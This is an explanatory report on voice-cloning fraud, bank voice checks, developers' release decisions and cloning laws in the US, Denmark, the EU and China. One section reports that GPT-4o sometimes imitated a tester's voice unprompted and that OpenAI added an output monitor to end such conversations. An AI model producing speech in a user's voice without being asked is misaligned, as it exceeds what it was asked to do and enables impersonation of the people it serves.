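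In 2023 Joseph Cox of Vice used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to get through the phone check on his Lloyds Bank account, and in 2024 a BBC reporter did the same at Santander and Halifax. These trials show that the checks can fail, but not how often. The reporters also had the other personal details the banks asked for, because the accounts were their own.

The second part of the ASVspoof 5 challenge measures how much a detector can add to a verifier. It gives each combined system a cost:

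cost = 1.58 × (customers rejected) + 0.16 × (other people accepted) + 0.84 × (fakes accepted)

Each bracket stands for a share between 0 and 1. A system that accepts everybody has a cost of 1. A verifier that never confuses two real people but accepts every fake would have a cost of 0.84, so recognising people accurately lowers the cost only a little unless the system also rejects clones. The best entry in Wang and colleagues' results had a cost of 0.28 with restricted training data and 0.07 with pre-trained models. The 0.07 is very good, but it comes from audiobook speech and a threshold chosen using the correct answers. The best detectors did worse on other collections, so a bank should expect a higher cost.

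Banks have mostly kept voice checks and added other checks around them. Lloyds told Vice that voice identification was optional and only one layer of its security. Santander told the BBC that it had seen no fraud from using voice identification. In March 2024, OpenAI urged institutions to phase out voice as a way into bank accounts. Two large suppliers have since left this market, though not necessarily because of cloning. Microsoft scheduled its speaker recognition service to end in September 2025, and Amazon announced that support for the voice check in Connect would end in May 2026.

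A voice check still stops an impostor who has stolen a customer's details but has no recording of the customer. It is weakest for people whose recordings are easy to find. A bank loses less from a false match if it treats a match as one sign among several. The 1 percent of genuine callers whom Microsoft's detector flagged could, for instance, confirm a payment in the bank's app.

### Checks that do not depend on the voice

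Someone who hangs up and dials a number they already know does not have to judge whether the caller's voice was real. This check works equally well against a perfect clone, a human mimic and an ordinary liar. The number has to come from the person's own contacts or an official source, because a fraudster can give out a number he controls and fake the caller ID.

Phone companies in the United States already attach a digital signature to many calls to confirm the caller's number, but the signature is only as reliable as the company that signs. Lingo Telecom signed the fake Biden calls of January 2024 with the highest level of confidence, although the caller had no right to use the number displayed.

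An agreed family word serves the same purpose when nobody answers the second call. The FBI recommended one in December 2024. A scammer using a cloned voice can say the word only if they know it, so it should not be something a stranger could find online, such as a pet's name. A question about a recent private conversation works similarly and needs no preparation.

The evidence that these checks work comes from a few cases, including those of the Ferrari executive and Deborah Del Mastro, who phoned her daughter only after she had sent the money. Researchers have not measured how many families remember their agreed word in an emergency, or how many victims would hang up after the caller has told them not to.

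Companies can take some of that burden off individuals by making the check mandatory. If every large payment or change to a supplier's account number requires a call back and a second approval, an employee does not need to suspect that the chief executive's voice is cloned before checking. The rule has to cover urgent and confidential payments too, since the defendants in New York allegedly asked for those.

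## What developers withheld and what the law requires, 2023 to 2026

How easily anyone can clone a voice depends on the companies that build the systems. Since 2023, some have kept their models private, some have sold cloning online for a few dollars, and some have released models for anyone to download. Lawmakers have mostly regulated phone calls, publication and labels rather than the software itself.

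### Microsoft and Meta keep their models

When Microsoft presented VALL-E in January 2023, it published a paper and sound samples but not the trained model. It warned on its project page that the model could be misused to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular person. It wrote that a version for general use should check that speakers approve the use of their voices and should come with a detector for the artificial speech. In 2024 Microsoft repeated this for VALL-E 2 and added that it had no plans to put the model into a product or expand public access.

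Meta also withheld Voicebox in June 2023, citing the risk of misuse.

Microsoft still sold voice cloning through Personal Voice, a cloud service introduced in late 2023 that copied a voice from about a minute of speech. Customers had to apply for access and upload a recording in which the speaker agreed to the copying. Microsoft could refuse a customer or close an account, which it could not do if people ran the model on their own computers.

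The VALL-E paper contained enough detail for others to rebuild the system. In August 2023 an independent developer released a trained version of VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual follow-up.

### ElevenLabs opens its service to everyone

ElevenLabs, founded in 2022, opened a public test of its voice cloning service in January 2023. Within days, 4chan users had made clips of cloned celebrity voices reading racist and violent texts. In one clip, a clone of the actress Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*.

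ElevenLabs said that free, anonymous accounts had produced almost all the harmful material, and it limited cloning to paying customers. Payment makes a customer easier to trace but does not show that the speaker agreed to be cloned. In June 2023 the company released software that recognises speech generated by its own system. In early 2024 it began to block cloning of some election candidates' voices.

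Charging for access did not prevent the fake Biden robocall of January 2024, whose maker spent about a dollar. ElevenLabs suspended the account only after the call had gone out.

### OpenAI limits Voice Engine

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second clip. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in ChatGPT, but only a small group of partners could clone new voices. These partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use.

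OpenAI said any wide release of such technology should include a check that the original speaker had knowingly added their voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices the service would not copy. A year later, the preview was still closed to the public. After that, OpenAI added custom voices to its developer service, but limited them to approved customers and required a recording of the speaker reading a set consent phrase.

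### GPT-4o speaks in a user's voice

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode from 2024, takes in speech and produces speech directly. In the model's system card, a safety report from August 2024, OpenAI also reported that GPT-4o had in rare cases imitated the voice of the person talking to it without being asked. In a recording from testing, the model suddenly shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's.

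The likely cause is the same mechanism that lets VALL-E clone voices. The user's speech is part of the model's input, and further training has to teach the model to answer in its own voice. If that training fails for a moment, the most natural continuation of the conversation may be more speech in the user's voice.

OpenAI added a second program that compares the output with the approved voice and ends the conversation if they differ. In OpenAI's tests, it caught every meaningful deviation, and 96 percent of its alarms in English were correct. The tendency remained in the model, however, so developers of similar speech models may have to prevent voice cloning even if their products do not offer it.

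### Microsoft releases VibeVoice and takes part of it back

In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, a voice-cloning model that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, in voices copied from short clips. Its licence allowed anyone to use, change and redistribute it. Microsoft added an inaudible watermark and a spoken notice that the audio came from AI.

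In early September Microsoft disabled the code page. It said it had found people using VibeVoice in ways that did not fit its stated purpose, but gave no details. The page later returned without the speech generation code. Microsoft also removed the largest model but left a smaller one online. By then others had copied both the code and the large model, and the licence allowed them to keep sharing their copies.

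In December 2025 Microsoft released a faster version with a fixed set of voices. It supplied each voice as a ready-made file and withheld the tool that makes these files from new clips. This is a more promising way to limit an open model than withdrawing it, because the company never releases the tool, though determined users may still be able to build a replacement.

### Consent checks at six companies

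Most people who want to clone a voice use an online service, so the checks at these services matter. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested six of them in March 2025. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four did not take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning.

Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. They only asked users to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar declaration, that they had the right to copy the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). The researchers cloned voices from publicly accessible recordings, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

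Resemble AI asked for live speech instead of an uploaded file, but the researchers easily got around this. Descript asked for a recording of a specific consent statement. IT Brew describes Descript's check as easy to bypass, whereas NBC Miami calls it somewhat effective. NBC Miami reports that a custom voice cost $5 at ElevenLabs and $1 at Resemble AI, and was free at the other four companies. One of the companies told reporters it had robust safeguards.

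The test measured whether a user could create a clone without showing consent, not how often companies later notice abuse and close accounts. Some services may have changed their checks since March 2025.

Consumer Reports wants companies to confirm consent by technical means. A service could show the user a new sentence to read aloud, then use a speaker verifier to compare that reading with the reference clip. This would stop someone who has only a video of a stranger and no other tools. It would not be foolproof, because verifiers accept many cloned voices.

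It would also turn away people who can no longer speak.

### Giving people their voices back

People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, often lose the ability to speak. Older voice banking services asked them to record hundreds of sentences or more while they still could. In 2023, Apple's Personal Voice reduced this to about 15 minutes of reading aloud. For the many people who are diagnosed too late for that, or who lose their speech suddenly through a stroke or an operation, zero-shot cloning can work from an old home video.

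One of OpenAI's partners, the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island, used Voice Engine for a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. Her doctors took the reference audio from a video she had made for a school project. In July 2024 US Representative Jennifer Wexton, who had a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House in a copy of her earlier voice made with ElevenLabs' software.

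Researchers at the University of California, Davis combined voice cloning with a brain implant for Casey Harrell, a man with ALS. The implant's software decoded the words he was trying to say, and a speech system read them aloud in a voice modelled on recordings from before his illness.

In March 2026 ElevenLabs promised free voice restoration to a million people who have permanently lost their voices, and valued the offer at $1 billion.

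A supervised service can help these patients, with a doctor or relative confirming the request in place of a spoken consent check. So their needs are a good argument against banning cloning, but a weaker one for letting everyone download the models. Stronger arguments for downloadable models are that users can keep recordings of themselves on their own computers, detector developers can generate as many fakes as they need for training, and small teams can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect.

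### Whether withholding still helps

Keeping VALL-E private in January 2023 withheld a real advance over YourTTS and other open systems, but the advantage did not last long. Later that year, the company Coqui released XTTS, which copies a voice from a few seconds of audio. Coqui announced in January 2024 that it was closing, but XTTS remained available.

By 2026 several downloadable models scored above ByteDance's unreleased Seed-TTS for similarity. Withholding a model of 2023 or 2024 quality therefore now does little to stop a capable fraudster from cloning a voice. Even at first, withholding models caused little delay, because ElevenLabs opened its service to the public in the same month that Microsoft presented VALL-E.

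Restrictions on popular services can still be useful. The man who made the Biden recording paid for ElevenLabs although XTTS was free, presumably because the website was easier to use. A consent check could stop some people like him, and an account leaves records for investigators. Nobody has published reliable figures on which tools fraudsters use, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

The case for withholding may also be stronger when an ability is new. If a developer had the first system that could convincingly converse as a particular person for an hour, with that person's habits and sense of humour, withholding it might again delay misuse.

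### Calls in a cloned voice

American prosecutors can charge voice-cloning scams as wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, without a law specific to cloning. Most of the newer rules cover cases where nobody steals money, or give people a way to act before a prosecutor does.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers need the prior consent of the person they call to use such a voice, except in emergencies and a few other cases. The ruling gives no rights to the person whose voice the caller copied.

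People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The FCC and state attorneys general can also act against callers. The act covers calls from abroad to people in the United States, though collecting money from those callers may be difficult.

Courts are now less certain to follow the FCC's ruling in private lawsuits. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of this act. A judge could in theory rule that a cloned voice is not "artificial", but that seems unlikely because the word's ordinary meaning supports the FCC.

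### A right to one's own voice

Copyright protects a recording of a voice but not the voice itself. Two actors sued Lovo, one of the companies in the Consumer Reports test, for allegedly selling copies of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let their claims under the state's likeness and consumer protection laws continue. Americans in states with weaker laws of this kind have less basis for a similar suit.

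Tennessee, home of the Nashville music industry, strengthened its law with the ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. It forbids anyone to publish or perform an identifiable person's voice, real or simulated, if they know the person has not authorised it. The person can seek a court order, damages and the profits from the copy. A violation can also be a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist under contract.

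The ELVIS Act also covers people who distribute software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. This might well include a model trained to sing in one famous singer's voice, but probably not a general cloning model that is also used for dubbing and voice restoration.

The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the bill would let every individual control the use of their voice and likeness in digital replicas, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones. Heirs could hold the right for up to 70 years after the person's death, according to Particle.news' *Senate Judiciary Panel Clears No Fakes Act*. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*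 reports that penalties could reach $750,000 and that a licence to use somebody's replica could last no longer than ten years. The limit on licences would prevent young performers from signing away their voices for life.

Online services would have to remove a replica after receiving a valid notice. This may help a victim more than damages would, because the person who uploaded the clip may be anonymous or have no money.

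The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, the latest step listed in LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). The House of Representatives had its own version, but Tech Jacks Solutions noted in June that the House committee had not yet taken it up. The bill has no legal force unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

### Denmark's repeated delays

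Denmark is attempting something similar through its copyright law. The government reached a broad political agreement on the plan in June 2025 and later set start dates of 31 March and then 1 July 2026, but both passed without a new law. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), and Danes did not yet have this protection in early December 2026.

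The bill would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without their consent. It would protect everyone, and would also cover imitations of artists' performances. In an earlier draft, summarised by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the protection lasted for 50 years after death.

The main remedy is to have an unauthorised copy removed. Once such copies are illegal, a victim can report them to a platform under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on illegal online content. Jakob Engel-Schmidt, Stampe's predecessor, said in 2025 that victims might also receive compensation and that platforms ignoring the rules could face severe fines.

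The European Commission raised a problem with the earlier Danish draft. According to COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for limits on copyright, the draft protected people only where an imitation was likely to confuse viewers or listeners. EU law requires labels on deepfakes, and a label removes the confusion, so someone could have published a correctly labelled copy of a singer's voice against her wishes without breaking the Danish rule.

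Critics also object to treating a voice as intellectual property. In most of Europe, a person's voice and image fall under personality rights, which the person cannot transfer. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) describes the Danish plan as a significant departure from that tradition. Critics worry that people might sell or sign away control of their own voices.

Other European countries use criminal law. In France, it is a crime to share an AI-generated copy of someone's voice without their consent, unless the copy is obviously artificial or labelled. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the copy appears online. In 2025, Italy introduced a sentence of one to five years for sharing deceptive AI-made or AI-altered content without the consent of the person it harms.

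### Labels in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer a speech generator, to add a mark that software can read. Deployers, who use such a system in their work, must disclose any deepfake they publish. A dubbing company might therefore rely on its supplier for the mark but have to add the notice itself. The act does not require the consent of the person whose voice is copied.

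The rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable mark, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The duty to disclose deepfakes had no grace period, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. For small companies, the lower of the two limits applies. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says nobody has to label content published before the rules applied.

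China's rules are more detailed. Since 1 September 2025, online services have had to put two labels on artificial speech that might mislead people. One is audible, and can be a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The other identifies the provider in the file's metadata, the hidden information stored with a recording.

Platforms in China must check uploaded files for the hidden label and warn users about content that appears artificial. The rules forbid maliciously removing or forging the labels. They set no new fines and refer to penalties in existing laws. Users can ask for a file without the audible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

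Since January 2023, China has required services that edit voices to tell users to inform the person concerned and get their separate consent. The country's civil code also protects a person's voice much as it protects their image. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, because companies had used her recordings to create and sell an AI voice without her permission.

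### Fraudsters abroad and downloaded models

Few of these rules would trouble a criminal in another country who runs a cloning model on his own computer:

| | A person abroad | A downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling | Covers calls to people in the US, but fines are hard to collect | Covers the call, not the model |
| ELVIS Act | A victim can sue if a Tennessee court has jurisdiction | Covered only if unauthorised copying is its primary purpose |
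| NO FAKES bill | Removal from online services would be the main remedy | A 2025 version covered only products primarily designed to copy specific people without permission |
| EU AI Act | Covers foreign providers that serve the EU, and foreign deployers if people use the output there | Open systems must also add marks, but users can remove them |
| Danish bill | Removal within Denmark | Covers shared imitations, not the model |
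| China's labelling rules | Cover services offered to the public in China | Do not clearly cover a model published only for download |

The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025) acknowledges that the rules would apply only in Denmark, so an imitation could stay visible elsewhere.

The Danish bill concerns sharing, so it would probably not cover a private phone call to a single victim. Labelling laws technically cover some fraudulent uses, but a scammer will not disclose that the voice is artificial. These laws help by making honest content easier to recognise and by putting duties on companies that regulators can find.

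Ordinary fraud law reaches further in practice because countries already cooperate to enforce it, as they did in the arrests in the $129 million case. Investigators must still identify the suspects, and another country must hand them over.

### Satire and free speech

Laws on voice copies can also restrict jokes and political criticism. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls published a mock campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made fun of her. California passed a law that September against deceptive election deepfakes. Kohls sued, and within weeks a federal judge blocked most of the law. The judge accepted that deepfakes pose real risks, but found that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. In August 2025 he ruled that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

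The NO FAKES bill has exceptions for news and parody, but its opponents expect platforms to remove lawful material anyway, because a platform risks a penalty for wrongly keeping a clip online and risks little for deleting a lawful one. Ground News reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and NetChoice, a group representing technology companies, oppose the bill for such reasons. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three Republican senators also raised free-speech concerns before voting for the bill.

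Supporters, including the bill's sponsor in the House, reply that it targets unauthorised replicas and leaves protected speech alone (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The revised bill also lets people contest a removal by sending a counter-notice. This would help the maker of a song parody, who can wait for a decision, more than someone whose political joke is removed two days before an election. If platforms had to wait before removing material, however, the delay could favour harmful fakes.

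In Denmark, the dispute is over a limit on the exception for satire, parody and criticism of the powerful. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, explains that the earlier draft allowed these uses unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The bill of October 2026 keeps this limit, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

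Justitia, a Danish legal think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". In a question recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, the government was presented with that objection and asked whether deepfakes had ever demonstrably threatened Danish democracy. Good satire often resembles the real thing for at least a few seconds, so an unclear definition could discourage people from publishing it.

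Stampe told B.T. that somebody had turned her photograph into a video in which she seemed to speak, and that a satire label at the end would not have made it feel less intrusive. She admits that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to decide. But a court can take months to rule on a clip, and until then the platform decides whether it stays available.
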